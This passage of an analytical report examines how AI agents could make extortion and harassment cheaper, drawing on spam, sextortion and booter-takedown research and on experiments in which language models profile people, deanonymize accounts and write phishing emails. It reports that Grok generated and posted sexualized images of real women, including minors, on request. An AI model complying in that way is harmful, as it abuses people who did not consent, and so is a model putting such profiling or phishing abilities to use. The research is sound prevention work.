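Email made contacting people almost free, and researchers have measured how often spam led to an attempted purchase. Herley's example of a scalable attack is the spam campaign studied in *Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008). The researchers infiltrated part of a network of hijacked computers that was sending advertisements for an online pharmacy. They changed the links to lead to a harmless copy of the shop, where they could count attempted purchases. Over 26 days, the campaign brought about 10,500 visits and 28 attempted purchases, or one attempted purchase for every 12.5 million emails sent. Mail filters stopped roughly three-quarters of the messages before delivery.

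Sending spam cost almost nothing, so spammers could survive on a response rate too low for most businesses. They also had no reason to choose recipients and sent the same message to everyone with an address. Scaled up to the whole network, revenue came to about $3.5 million a year.

Extortion relies on fear, though, while selling pills relies on persuasion. The closest historical parallel to automated extortion began in 2018, when spammers started sending bulk emails that claimed to have filmed recipients through their webcams while they watched pornography, and demanded payment in Bitcoin. The senders usually had no such video. Many of the emails quoted one of the recipient's old passwords, copied from a leaked database, which made the claim look plausible. This crude tailoring cost almost nothing because a program could insert each password automatically.

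In *Spams meet Cryptocurrencies*, Paquet-Clouston, Romiti and colleagues (2019) extracted Bitcoin addresses from 4.3 million sextortion spam emails and traced the payments through Bitcoin's public ledger. The campaigns took in at least $1.3 million over eleven months, and a single person or group probably controlled most of the campaigns' money. Dividing that sum by 4.3 million gives about 30 cents per email, but the true yield was lower by an unknown amount because the collection holds only some of the emails the spammers sent.

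Those emails offer two lessons about extortion by agents. First, an empty threat sent to millions of strangers can still earn someone a living, even when many victims are skeptical and everyone gets the same wording. Second, the spammers did not need money mules, because Bitcoin goes straight to the extortionist. This loosens the firmest limit on volume, but victims have to work out how to buy cryptocurrency, and some who would have paid by bank transfer presumably gave up.

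### Sexualized images made with Grok

In the winter of 2025–26, editing images for abuse became cheaper, and most of the offenders weren't after money. Elon Musk's company xAI, which owns the social network X, gave its chatbot Grok the ability to edit images in December 2025, at first free with daily limits. Grok has an account on X and replies publicly when a user mentions it under someone's post. Users began asking it to alter photographs of women so that they appeared undressed, in bikinis or in sexual poses, and it posted the results publicly.

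*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) describes the steps that Grok removed for offenders on X. Previously, an offender had to find a specialized tool, obtain and upload a picture of his target, generate the image in private, and then publish it somewhere else. On X, the tool, the picture and the audience were already in one place, so a single request could both generate and publish the image. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that 95% of mentions of Grok in its sample were replies to other people's posts, and that plain requests worked without bypassing any safeguard.

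Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted more than 4.4 million images posted by Grok between December 31 and January 8, against 311,762 in the nine days before. They estimated that at least 1.8 million of the later images were sexualized pictures of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaigning research group, used a broader definition and estimated about three million sexualized images. These included some 23,000 of children, a figure extrapolated from 101 such images in a sample of 20,000. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reports a separate count by the researcher Genevieve Oh, who found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressed images an hour over one day. That is about 160,000 a day, the same order of magnitude as the daily averages implied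 by the other two estimates. For comparison, Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual videos of real people, held 43,000 videos at its peak.

The new tool alone does not explain the fourteenfold jump, because it was already available for at least part of the nine days before. On December 31, Musk posted a picture of himself in a bikini, made with Grok, and interest surged. The publicity showed many people that this was possible, and a joke from the platform's owner suggested that it was acceptable, which is the kind of excuse that situational crime prevention tries to remove. In the AI Forensics sample, collected between December 25 and January 1, 53% of Grok's images already showed people in minimal attire. So low effort probably created the opportunity and publicity brought in many more users. An agent that made harassment equally easy but that few people had heard of would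 not spread like this.

X responded around January 9 by limiting image generation through Grok's account to paying subscribers. About five days later, it said the account would no longer produce images of real people in revealing clothing. The available figures measure different things, so they can't be combined to show a continuous decline.

| Source | Period | What counts | Share of Grok's images |
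|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | December 25 to January 1 | People in minimal attire | 53% |
| Conger and colleagues | December 31 to January 8 | Sexualized images of women | At least 41% |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | December 29 to January 8 | Sexualized images of anyone | About 65% |
| AI Forensics | January 13 to 14 | People in minimal attire | Under 10% |
| Fontana and colleagues | February 19 to March 27 | Conversations where a user asked for an intimate image of a real person and Grok complied | About 3% |

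The two AI Forensics rows use the same measure and show a large fall. Conger and colleagues also report that the paid-only limit cut the number of images significantly. The effect of the price is hard to separate from that of the filters, because the two came within a week of each other while public anger was peaking. AI Forensics complains that X had turned the restriction into a source of income, since verified users went from making 22% of the images to virtually all of them. That is a fair criticism of the company's motives, but a fee also deters casual users and leaves a payment record, so it raises both effort and risk.

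The January estimates also overstate the abuse of real people to some extent. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* notes that the Center's figure doesn't separate altered photographs from pictures of invented people. Fontana and colleagues tried to separate the two. They collected about two million public conversations with Grok, kept the 50,041 with an image they could still retrieve, had a language model flag likely abuse, and then checked all 2,643 flagged conversations by hand. That left 1,526 cases. In 57 of them the user claimed to be the person in the picture, so consent was possible. The study has no data from before the restrictions, so it can't show how much they reduced abuse under this narrower definition, only that some of it continued after them.

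Of the 839 users behind the 1,526 surviving cases, 170 accounted for 56% of the cases, and the nine most active for 20%, or about 34 images each. A few persistent people can make many images when each takes one sentence. The users did this in public, under accounts that anyone could look up. Being visible had apparently worried New Jersey's callers, but it is only a risk if somebody acts on it. Fontana and colleagues cite an earlier audit of X in which researchers reported nonconsensual sexual images through the channel meant for them. X removed none within three weeks, but it quickly took down images that the researchers reported as copyright violations.

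The restrictions also had gaps. Bloomberg Law's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) noted at the time that the separate Grok app still made pictures for people who didn't pay. Nine journalists then tested the new curbs for Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026). They uploaded photographs of themselves and asked Grok for sexualized versions, often adding that the person in the picture had not consented. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests between January 14 and 16, according to dev.ua's *Grok continues to create sexualized photos of people without their consent*. Months later, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reported that such images of famous women were still on the service.

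Partial blocks have failed before. In 1990, the managers of New York's Port Authority Bus Terminal blocked international dialing on their pay phones to stop hustlers from selling stolen long-distance calls. The hustlers left but soon came back after finding another way onto the international lines. Bichler and Clarke report that fraud fell sharply only after the managers closed off 110 of the phones outside rush hours and later reprogrammed them.

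### Who the targets were

Economic theory predicts that when each attempt takes little effort, offenders will target people they would not have spent an hour on before. Among the people sexualized in Fontana and colleagues' cases, 25% were content creators, 24% celebrities and 23% private individuals, and 81% appeared to be women. The public-role categories are unreliable, because the model that assigned them agreed with human judges only 52% of the time. Still, a sizable minority were not famous, and 86% of the conversations concerned a single person.

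Requests on the anonymous forum 4chan target ordinary people much more often than requests to Grok do. In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) found that about 75% of the 12,615 requests there for faked nude images were for people who weren't celebrities. They conclude that abuse is shifting towards users' acquaintances as the technical barriers fall. The figure is consistent with that conclusion but doesn't establish it, because data from a single period can't show a shift, and people may have little need to request fakes of celebrities when so many already exist. The difference from Grok may also come from the setting, since an offender on X replies to a stranger's post he has seen, while one on 4chan brings a photograph of someone he already had in mind.

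Grok posted 4.4 million images in nine days, and X's own controls stopped most of that in about a week. Regulators have moved more slowly. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows that the British regulator opened a case on January 12, later narrowed it to illegal content, and was still gathering evidence in October. In the European Union, *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) found that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok. The European Commission's investigation was still undecided in early December, when a ban on nudification tools took effect.

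### From fixed messages to agents that adapt

AI agents can respond to the people they target, which none of these technologies could do. Spam emails and robocalls repeated fixed text, and Grok altered a picture on request but did nothing further. Because of this difference, some of the historical figures probably don't apply to AI agents, though others do.

The way people responded to cheap messaging probably transfers best to AI agents, because it depends on the people using the tool. Senders of spam, robocalls and sextortion emails all went for volume and stopped choosing their targets, and there is little reason to expect extortionists with agents to be more restrained. Past sales rates are a poorer guide. The rate of one sale per 12.5 million spam emails was for advertisements that couldn't respond to replies, and filters had removed most of them. An agent that can respond to a doubtful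 reply should do better per target, just as machine-tailored phishing got more clicks than generic emails, but the spam data don't show how much better.

AI agents may change abuse most where the need for human conversation limits it, as it seems to with robocalls. The number of robocalls fell when call centers closed, which suggests that this need was holding the volume down even though dialing cost next to nothing. If agents take over the conversation, that limit disappears, and the 58.5 billion calls of 2019 may understate how many calls cheap dialing can support.

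The example of caller ID is harder to apply to AI agents. To the extent that caller ID deterred abuse, it did so by making callers afraid of being identified. A number or account that an agent has opened leads first to the agent, so the user behind it may feel safe even when the victim can see which account is writing to her. Deterring that user would require a record linking the account to a person, such as a payment or a verified phone line, and someone willing to follow it.

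Evidence from earlier technologies also doesn't show how long a campaign against one person would last if it were automated. The nine heaviest users in Fontana and colleagues' sample still had to choose each picture and type each request, and the men who repeatedly telephoned the same woman in the 1980s had to make each call themselves.

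## Whether blocked abuse moves elsewhere: reviews and takedown studies

Hustlers at New York's bus terminal found another line after its managers blocked international calls. In New Jersey, abusive callers apparently did not start calling areas without Caller ID when other parts of the state got it. A countermeasure against harassment or extortion is much more useful if most offenders respond like the New Jersey callers.

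Displacement can take several forms. Clarke and Weisburd, in *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits* (1994), credit the criminologist Thomas Reppetto with first describing five. In online abuse they would look something like this:

- Place: a harasser loses his account on one social network and opens one on another.
- Time: he waits until the moderators have gone home.
- Target: an extortionist whose adult victims have stopped paying turns to teenagers.
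- Method: he fabricates a sexual image because he can no longer trick people into sending a real one.
- Offence: he gives up extortion and goes into investment fraud.

Some criminologists also count it as displacement when an offender stops but someone else takes up the opportunity he left. Robert Barr and Ken Pease pointed out that displacement can be benign, as when a less serious crime replaces a more serious one. For example, an extortionist might turn to spamming, which frightens far fewer people.

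Diffusion of benefits works through two processes, which Clarke and Weisburd call deterrence and discouragement. In deterrence, offenders overestimate how far a new risk extends. A bus fleet in the north of England had live cameras on two of its 80 double-deckers and dummy cameras on three more, yet vandalism fell sharply across the whole fleet. One of the camera buses had toured the local schools, and the children knew that cameras had caught some vandals but not which buses had them. In the car parks of an English university, thefts and vandalism fell from 138 to 65 in the year after cameras went up, according to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, and the one lot that the cameras didn't cover improved as much as the rest.

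Discouragement means that the crime no longer seems worth the effort, even if the risk is unchanged. On one British housing estate, many burglars were after the coins in gas and electricity meters. A prevention project replaced the meters only in homes that burglars had already broken into, but burglary fell across the whole estate. A burglar could no longer count on finding a meter with cash in it, and breaking into houses until he found one was too much work.

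How much displacement to expect depends on why people offend. If criminals have a fixed drive to commit crime, blocking one crime leads them to commit another. If they respond to circumstances, as Clarke argues, they will switch only when another crime offers about the same benefit without much more effort or risk. A German law requiring motorcycle helmets provided an unplanned test. Motorcycle thefts fell because thieves who rode off without a helmet now stood out. Thefts of cars and bicycles did not rise substantially in response, perhaps because they are less thrilling to steal.

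### What the reviewers counted

Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention that had looked for displacement or diffusion. Many evaluators made more than one check, for instance of neighboring streets and of other types of crime, for a total of 572. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* breaks the results down by type.

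| Type | Checks | Displacement | Diffusion of benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 62 (23%) | 100 (37%) |
| Offence | 140 | 36 (26%) | 22 (16%) |
| Target | 80 | 26 (33%) | 19 (24%) |
| Method | 49 | 11 (22%) | 6 (12%) |
| Time | 31 | 11 (36%) | 5 (16%) |
| All | 572 | 146 (26%) | 152 (27%) |

At least 47% of the checks therefore found neither. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A* counts 574 checks, which makes no real difference. Criminologists usually quote the totals, and they are right that displacement is far from inevitable.

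However, displacement and diffusion were nearly tied only because of the results for place. Across the other four types, displacement turned up in 84 of 300 checks (28%) and diffusion in 52 (17%). Place is also the type with the most doubtful online counterpart. Benefits spread to the next street because offenders avoid the whole neighborhood, and a social network has no equivalent of a next street. Diffusion, the more encouraging finding, may therefore carry over to online abuse less well than displacement.

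These percentages are rough. Two reviewers independently judged whether each check was consistent with displacement or diffusion, and many of the original evaluations were too weak to show whether either had occurred. Evaluators checked for changes in timing only 31 times, and if they mostly did so where they already suspected a change, the 36% figure is too high.

The table shows how often crime moved but not how much. In 13 of the evaluations, Guerette and Bowers could compare the crime that moved to nearby places with the crime prevented, and on average less moved than was prevented. The weighted displacement quotient can express this comparison. It divides the change in the surrounding area by the change in the protected area, after adjusting both for the trend in a comparison area. Suppose burglaries fall from 200 to 150 on a protected estate, rise from 100 to 110 around it and stay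 level in the comparison area. The quotient is 10 divided by −50, or −0.2, which means that a fifth of the reduction moved to the surrounding area. A positive quotient means that the surrounding area improved too.

Later reviews reached similar conclusions about police work concentrated on small areas. *Spatial Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits Among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives* (Bowers, Johnson and colleagues, 2011) found 44 eligible studies and pooled 16 of them. Crime fell significantly in the targeted areas, and any rise nearby was not statistically significant. Diffusion, in which crime also falls nearby, was more likely than displacement. Over larger areas, the pooled results of 20 studies show a significant fall in crime and no significant displacement or diffusion. Crime prevention projects have also reduced crime even when offenders switched tactics. After one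 project put gates across the alleys behind houses, burglars eventually began to enter through the front more often, but total burglary still fell substantially.

A few researchers have asked offenders whether they moved elsewhere. David Weisburd and his co-authors studied two street crime sites that police were targeting in Jersey City, and the streets around them. The Crime and Justice Research Alliance's *David Weisburd* reports that the benefits of such policing spread to nearby areas. Offenders said they stayed put partly because other people controlled the alternative spots. After a crackdown on street prostitution in London, many of the women gave it up altogether because they had only done it for easy money.

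Evaluators can find displacement only where they look for it. Pease observed that if some thwarted burglars turn to robbery, some to check fraud and some to drug dealing, even total displacement would be hidden by the normal fluctuations in each crime. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing concedes that offenders may move to another jurisdiction or to crimes that are hard to detect, such as internet fraud. Extortion by message would be just as hard to detect, so a burglar who switched to threatening strangers online would have counted as a success in nearly all of these evaluations.

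### Seizing the services that sell attacks

The internet has no surrounding area where researchers can look for displaced crime, but for one type of cheap attack they can estimate the number of offences worldwide. Websites called booters let customers knock a person's internet connection or a website offline by flooding it with traffic. A month's subscription typically costs $10 to $20, and using one requires almost no technical skill. Customers use booters to throw opponents out of online games and to disrupt school exams, and Karami, Park and McCoy note that subscribers can also cheaply extort, harass and intimidate people. By one analysis, 98% of the British victims and 89% of the American ones were home users. Booters gave unskilled people the ability to carry out these attacks, roughly as AI agents might do for harassment.

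Collier, Thomas and colleagues, in *Booting the Booters* (2019), estimated how attacks changed when police or companies interfered with this market. They recorded attacks using decoy machines that attackers mistook for equipment they could exploit, then fitted a seasonal trend and measured how far the weekly count fell below it. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, in *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025), applied the same kind of model to four datasets covering two later waves of seizures.

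| Action | Date | Fall in attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large hacking forum closes its booter section | October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks |
| Police seize the largest booter | April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks |
| FBI seizes 15 web addresses | December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks |
| Police seize 49 web addresses | December 2022 | 20–40% | About 6 weeks |
| Police seize 13 more | May 2023 | No clear fall | None |

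Collier and colleagues looked for dips in the data first and then matched them to events, so they acknowledge that some matches could be coincidence. Still, the dips appear in both the decoy data and the running totals booters publish about themselves.

The longest effect came from HackForums's decision to stop hosting booter advertisements and discussions after the forum's owner spoke by phone with an FBI agent. The booters stayed online, but new customers had more trouble finding them. Some users moved to a replacement forum, which had almost 800 members when it closed in 2018, and individual booters set up their own chat channels.

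The seizures of December 2018 show displacement between suppliers. Three booters had dominated the market, and the FBI closed two of them. Some of their customers moved to smaller booters, which sometimes stopped working properly under the extra load. Attacks did not start growing again until March, when one of the seized booters returned under a similar name. The surviving large booter ended up with about 60% of the market.

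In December 2022 the FBI, Britain's National Crime Agency and the Dutch police took down 48 booters (sites that sell denial-of-service attacks), about half of all those operating. Twenty-five came back, half of them within 19 hours, mostly at addresses that closely resembled the old ones. But few of their customers followed, and visits to the returning sites were 80–90% below the earlier level. Attacks also fell, though part of that drop was probably seasonal, since two of the four data sets show a significant dip the previous Christmas, when there was no takedown.

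The second wave, in May 2023, hit 11 booters, nine of them for the second time. All 11 returned, half of them within 42 hours. The operators had evidently learned from the first wave, when they typically needed eight hours to get a newly bought address working. Those the police hit again typically needed only one hour.

Oddly, attacks recovered in six weeks even though visits to the re-emerged sites stayed low. Vu and colleagues suggest that customers went to new services or used other kinds of attack. The two largest booters survived both waves, but neither grew much after the first, and small newcomers made up the difference. Another possible explanation is that the customers who disappeared had never ordered many attacks. Vu and colleagues think the people who kept visiting after the first wave were a smaller and more committed group. Such concentration would not be unusual. Among the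 people who used Grok to sexualize others' photographs, a fifth accounted for more than half of the cases.

The researchers logged visits to the seized addresses and found that 75% of about 653,000 visitors tried only one of them. They couldn't see visits to booters that the police had not seized, so some of these visitors may have gone there instead of giving up. The other 25% evidently knew of an alternative or soon found one.

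Blocking payments gives clearer evidence of customers giving up. In the mid-2010s, researchers and police got PayPal to cut off booters. *Booted*, by Brunt, Pandey and McCoy, describes one large booter that had launched 915,000 attacks and earned more than $597,000 in two years. It started taking Bitcoin instead, but only 11% of the customers who had paid through PayPal switched. *Undermining Cybercrime*, by Pandey, Brunt and McCoy, likewise found from the booter's leaked records that customers used to ordinary payment methods were unlikely to change. A fairly small nuisance stopped most people who had already paid for attacks from paying that booter again, though some may have found another that still took PayPal. The booter probably stayed profitable until the police arrested its operators.

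### Warning people who are looking for an attack

From late December 2017 to June 2018, the National Crime Agency spent a few thousand pounds on Google advertisements that appeared when someone in Britain searched for booters. The advertisements warned that booter attacks were illegal but did not make them any harder to carry out. Collier and colleagues indexed attacks on Britain and the United States to 100 in June 2016 and compared the trend lines. Between 2017 and the campaign period, the American slope rose from 5.3 to 6.8, while the British slope fell from 3.2 to −0.1. Attacks on five other countries, including France and Germany, also kept rising until police seized the largest booter in April 2018. Attacks on Britain began to grow again a few months after the advertisements stopped.

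Collier and colleagues doubt that fear of punishment explains this. Many customers believed that booting was harmless and more or less legal. The advertisements may have put off newcomers by contradicting that belief, a method Clarke calls removing excuses.

The evidence from later campaigns is less encouraging. *The effect of online ad campaigns on DDoS-attacks* (Moneva and Leukfeldt, 2023) evaluated seven campaigns that police ran in six European countries in 2021 and 2022, using data on about two million attacks in those countries and six similar ones without campaigns. The results were mixed, and the campaigns were not clearly effective in the short term. Unlike the British campaign, some of them also warned against hacking, and Google cut the Norwegian one short for an alleged breach of its rules. But the British result comes from a single campaign in one country, and its advertisements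 drew only 517 clicks in the first month, which seems a small number to flatten a national trend, even allowing for searchers who read the warning and didn't click.

### Whether AI agents make it easier to switch

The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing explains the scarcity of displacement mostly by what switching demands of the offender. People know how to commit only certain crimes, they avoid places and methods they don't know, and even determined offenders need time to find a replacement. When the criminologists Bennett and Wright interviewed burglars in the 1980s, only 43% said that they would look for another target after one had defeated them. All of this comes from a world in which offenders had to do the switching themselves, which suggests the following argument:

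1. Many blocked offenders stop because the alternatives take skill, familiarity or time that they don't have.
2. An AI agent can supply a good part of all three.
3. So a blocked offender with an agent is more likely to switch than one without.

The conclusion also depends on effort being what holds these people back, rather than lack of interest, attachment to one victim or fear of a trap.

Agents can plausibly supply at least part of what the offender lacks. Someone who asks an agent to get a message to his former partner doesn't need to learn how an unfamiliar platform works if the agent can open the account and use the platform for him. For street crime, the chance of displacement falls with distance from the places an offender knows, a pattern criminologists call familiarity decay. With an agent, the tenth platform may be almost as familiar to him as the first. The agent can also look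 for alternatives while he is asleep or at work. Unlike the offenders in Jersey City, he doesn't have to worry about dealers who regard a street corner as theirs.

Agents help less when switching depends on other people's cooperation. An extortionist who loses his money mules has to find others willing to receive payments, and a banned harasser may need a phone number that the site will accept. I therefore expect agents to increase switching between targets, platforms and methods much more than switching between ways of getting paid.

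Casual offenders might stop when a measure blocks them. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing expects opportunists to give up and career criminals to carry on. Most booter customers seem to be opportunists. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters*, an account by the Cambridge researchers who studied the takedowns, describes typical customers as young and inexperienced, and very few of them tried to hide where they were connecting from.

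But people who quit over a small obstacle are the most likely to continue if something removes it. Suppose a measure blocks 100 offenders, of whom 20 would spend up to ten hours finding another way and 80 would spend only ten minutes. If switching takes five hours, only the 20 switch. The same is true if an agent cuts the work to one hour, but if it cuts the work to five minutes, all 100 switch. Displacement might therefore stay rare for some time as agents improve and then become common quite suddenly.

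An agent that could handle an unfamiliar payment might have kept many of the PayPal customers from leaving. If the British result is real, the police warning turned people back without making an attack any more difficult, so an agent would have had no work to take over. Measures that change what a person thinks of the act should therefore hold up better against agents than measures that only make it inconvenient.

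The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing rates expressive offenders, such as those with a grudge, as less likely to displace, since their motive usually belongs to a particular situation and fades when the situation changes. That is true of a fight outside a bar but not of a stalker, whose motive is tied to the victim. He won't turn to a stranger instead, so protecting her doesn't put anyone else in danger. But he may change the platform, the method or the hour, and AI agents make those changes easy.

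Two episodes suggest that blocking a group of angry people doesn't always calm them. After the Dutch police led the seizure of the largest booter in April 2018, attacks on the Netherlands rose by 146% for about four weeks but fell in several other countries. Collier and colleagues presume the attacks were reprisals. In late 2022, several technology companies tried to shut down an online forum devoted to hate and harassment. Vu and colleagues note that it recovered after a few months, although the companies could act faster than any court.

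Distrust is a barrier that agents can't easily lower. Before the 2022 seizures, the National Crime Agency set up fake booters that let visitors register and then warned them that they were breaking the law. At their peak, these sites drew about a third as many visits as the seized and re-emerged booters together, but interest collapsed within about a week. After the agency revealed the trick, forum users warned each other to stay away from such sites. Some operators were deterred too. Of the 48 booters in the first wave, 23 never returned, and one former operator was soon advertising for freelance programming work.

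An offender looking for a new service after a takedown can't tell whether the police are running it, and an AI agent can't tell either. How much this deters him depends on which kind of agent he uses. He would have the same fear about a criminal service that rents out AI agents, but not about an open-weight model on his own computer, because there is no seller to distrust. If he uses an agent from a mainstream company, he knows who the seller is and worries instead that the company keeps records and can close his account.

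Agents will probably cause more blocked abuse to move elsewhere, mostly to other platforms and methods, but are unlikely to make all of it move. Nobody appears to have tested this directly, though takedowns offer a way to do so. If agents make switching easier, fewer customers should disappear after the next wave of seizures than after the first, and attacks should recover in less than six weeks. A faster recovery wouldn't prove that agents were responsible, because booter operators already recovered faster in 2023 than in 2022 by being better prepared.

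Agents may also reduce diffusion of benefits, and discouragement seems more vulnerable than deterrence. Burglars on the housing estate gave up because finding the remaining coin meters took too much work. An extortionist whose agent can approach thousands of people for a few dollars doesn't mind if most of them are well protected, because the agent will find the rest. Deterrence should last longer, because although an agent can learn by trial and error which accounts block its messages, the offender can't tell from a delivered message whether somebody is keeping a record that leads back to him.

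## Experiments on automated profiling, persuasion and deception

Forecasts of cheaper attempts and easier switching assume that an AI agent can do an offender's work. Since 2024, researchers have tested parts of that work by using language models to search private files for secrets, identify the people behind anonymous accounts, write tailored emails and befriend strangers. They have also measured how often models refuse to help with abuse. These experiments cover the steps before a threat better than the threat itself, and none shows how people respond when a machine threatens them, because researchers cannot ethically blackmail volunteers.

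### Finding secrets in someone's files

Carlini and colleagues assumed that an attacker had already broken into a computer. In place of stolen files, they used half a million emails to and from 150 employees of Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001. They sorted the emails by employee and had the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet describe each person's relationships. For one man, it listed a woman who was apparently his wife, based on their emails about groceries and errands, and a coworker he flirted with and met in secret. It correctly concluded that he was having an affair, although the researchers had not asked about affairs and the clues were scattered across his emails.

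No other model the researchers tried could do this reliably, and processing all the mail would have cost several thousand dollars. A total of $3,000 would be $20 per employee, or $3,000 per valuable secret if the affair was the only one. Passwords were cheaper to find. A conventional search tool searched the whole collection for $1.50 and found about 300, but nearly a third of its hits were wrong. Small language models cost $60 to $100, and a language model found more than 600 passwords with under 5% of its hits wrong.

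Nobody appears to have repeated the affair search at 2026 prices, so its present cost is an estimate. The strongest models are still expensive. Claude Fable 5 launched in June 2026 at $10 per million input tokens (word fragments), according to *Behold Mythos!* (2026). But an attacker only needs a model as good as the one that worked in 2025, and models of a given ability tend to get cheaper. Carlini and colleagues found that a small model, GPT-4o mini, was better at finding passwords than the original GPT-4, at less than a hundredth of GPT-4's launch price. No source gives the equivalent fall in price for the affair search, but a 3-fold to 30-fold fall would bring its cost to between $100 and $1,000, or roughly $0.70 to $7 per employee.

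The same researchers ran a test on 540 photos that one of them had taken with a phone during 2024. An open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the maker's supervision, described each photo, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet summarized the descriptions. The two models recovered the names, birth dates, addresses and professions of family members from scanned documents among the photos. They also reconstructed that researcher's trips and found medical information on an invoice. The researchers estimated that a similar search would cost one cent per image, or about $5 for 540 photos.

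A similar search covered a million random pictures from the web. The model flagged 210 as financially sensitive, but only 12 were, so the researchers would have paid more than $800 for each useful picture. Models seem much better value for studying one person's files than for searching strangers' pictures for something useful.

These tests leave out the break-in, which is the hard part for a stranger, though a former partner may still know the password or have a copy of the photo library. The Enron emails have been public for more than twenty years, so the model may have been trained on them. The other test used only one author's camera roll. A secret is worth money only if its owner would pay to keep it, and neither test could measure that.

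### Naming the person behind an account

People who post under a pseudonym have usually been safe because identifying them took hours of skilled work. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI agent could do it. So that they could check the answers, they chose 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. They removed the links, names and other direct identifiers, and gave the agent a summary of what remained. The agent searched the web and named 226 of the 338 users (67%) correctly and 25 incorrectly, and gave no answer for the rest. Each run cost $1 to $4, which works out to between $1.50 and $6 per correct name. The researchers estimate that a human investigator could have taken hours on each user.

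Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that these accounts were easier to identify than most, since people who link to their LinkedIn pages aren't trying to hide. The agent named between 25% and 52% of the Reddit users in two smaller sets. A harder test used interviews with scientists that the AI company Anthropic had published after removing identifying details. The researchers chose 33 interviews in which the scientists discussed their past research. The agent offered 11 names, and the researchers judged nine of them correct (27% of the 33 interviews), though they couldn't be certain.

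They also built a system that compares an account with a fixed pool of candidates. A model extracts personal details from the posts, a search finds the most similar profiles, a second reasoning pass picks the best match, and the system discards low-confidence matches. When the researchers allowed only one wrong match in a hundred, it linked 45.1% of the Hacker News accounts to the right LinkedIn profile, compared with 0.1% for an older statistical method. The same system matched only 2.8% of Reddit users across different film forums, presumably because people reveal less about themselves when discussing films.

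If one in ten identifications is wrong, a person who doxxes ten anonymous critics will on average direct harassers at one stranger. Lermen and colleagues argue that error rates should carry over to real attacks, because a careful attacker can decline to guess. But an angry person who wants a name has less reason to be careful.

The paper also describes a stalker who starts from a known person and looks for her anonymous accounts. This may be the more dangerous use for a victim who has left an abusive partner and asks for advice online under another name. A former partner knows far more about her than her LinkedIn profile shows, including how she writes and what happened between them. The experiments did not give the model that kind of knowledge or include people who carefully avoid revealing details.

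### Getting a first response

Several research teams have sent AI-written phishing emails to real inboxes and counted who clicked a link. These trials come closest to testing an extortionist's first message, though they measured clicks rather than payments. Three of them differ in whom the researchers wrote to and how much they knew about the recipients. The oldest is Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, which appeared in a journal only in June 2026, as *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, but describes models from 2024. Czybik and colleagues ran the large university trial whose click rates and costs helped to show how cheap tailoring has become. Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, wrote to volunteers from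 two seniors' organizations in California.

| Trial | Recipients | Comparison | Clicks on AI emails | Cost per AI email |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heiding and colleagues | 101 people, recruited mainly around universities | Ordinary phishing 12%; expert-written 54% | 54%; with human corrections 56% | About 4 cents |
| Czybik and colleagues | About 7,700 university addresses | Generic 3.9%; tailored by a person 24.2% | 10.0% when tailored | About 3 cents |
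| Heiding and Lermen | 108 older people | None | 11% of people; 4.5% of emails | Not given |

The two trials differed in several ways that may explain the gap between 54% and 10%. Heiding's volunteers had signed up for targeted marketing emails and had told the researchers their affiliation and field. Czybik's recipients had been briefed on phishing at least a week earlier, and the system started with only their email addresses. It also ran on fairly small open-weight models, because the researchers assumed that a careful criminal would avoid the big companies' services.

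The 2024 trial is also weaker evidence than it looks that AI had caught up with human experts, because the experts wrote one email, about a research opportunity, for their whole group of about 25 people, while the model wrote a different one for each person. Czybik's human writers tailored each message, spending almost 12 hours on 100 emails, and they clearly beat the models. Only 99 of their emails arrived, so their 24.2% click rate comes from only 24 clicks. Newer models may have closed the gap, but neither trial can show that.

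Gathering more information about a person did not necessarily make the email more effective. Czybik and colleagues grouped recipients by how much public information the system had found about them. In the groups with little or moderate information, about 12% clicked, compared with about 6% of those with the most. The researchers found that the models paraphrased long profiles and lost the concrete details. People with more public information may also be warier. Either way, an ordinary person with only two or three facts online can still be targeted.

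Both trials depended on the emails arriving. Czybik's team had the university exempt its messages from the spam filter, but when the team ran 3,949 of them through the university's commercial filter, the filter flagged only one. Readers don't find such messages very suspicious either. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), one group of volunteers rated AI-written emails based on public social media posts as slightly more realistic than another group rated real phishing emails. The more personal an AI-written email seemed, the less suspicious they found it. However, the volunteers were only scoring examples and had nothing to lose by being wrong.

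The trial with older people had no comparison group, so it can't show whether AI emails work better on them than emails written by people. It does show that fairly generic messages from commercial chatbots can get clicks from people with money to lose. One of the 12 people who clicked, an 85-year-old retired physician, told the researchers that he had recently almost lost money to a real scam, but his bank had declined the transaction. The bank was the capable guardian in his case, and click rates don't measure that kind of protection.

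### Winning trust over a week

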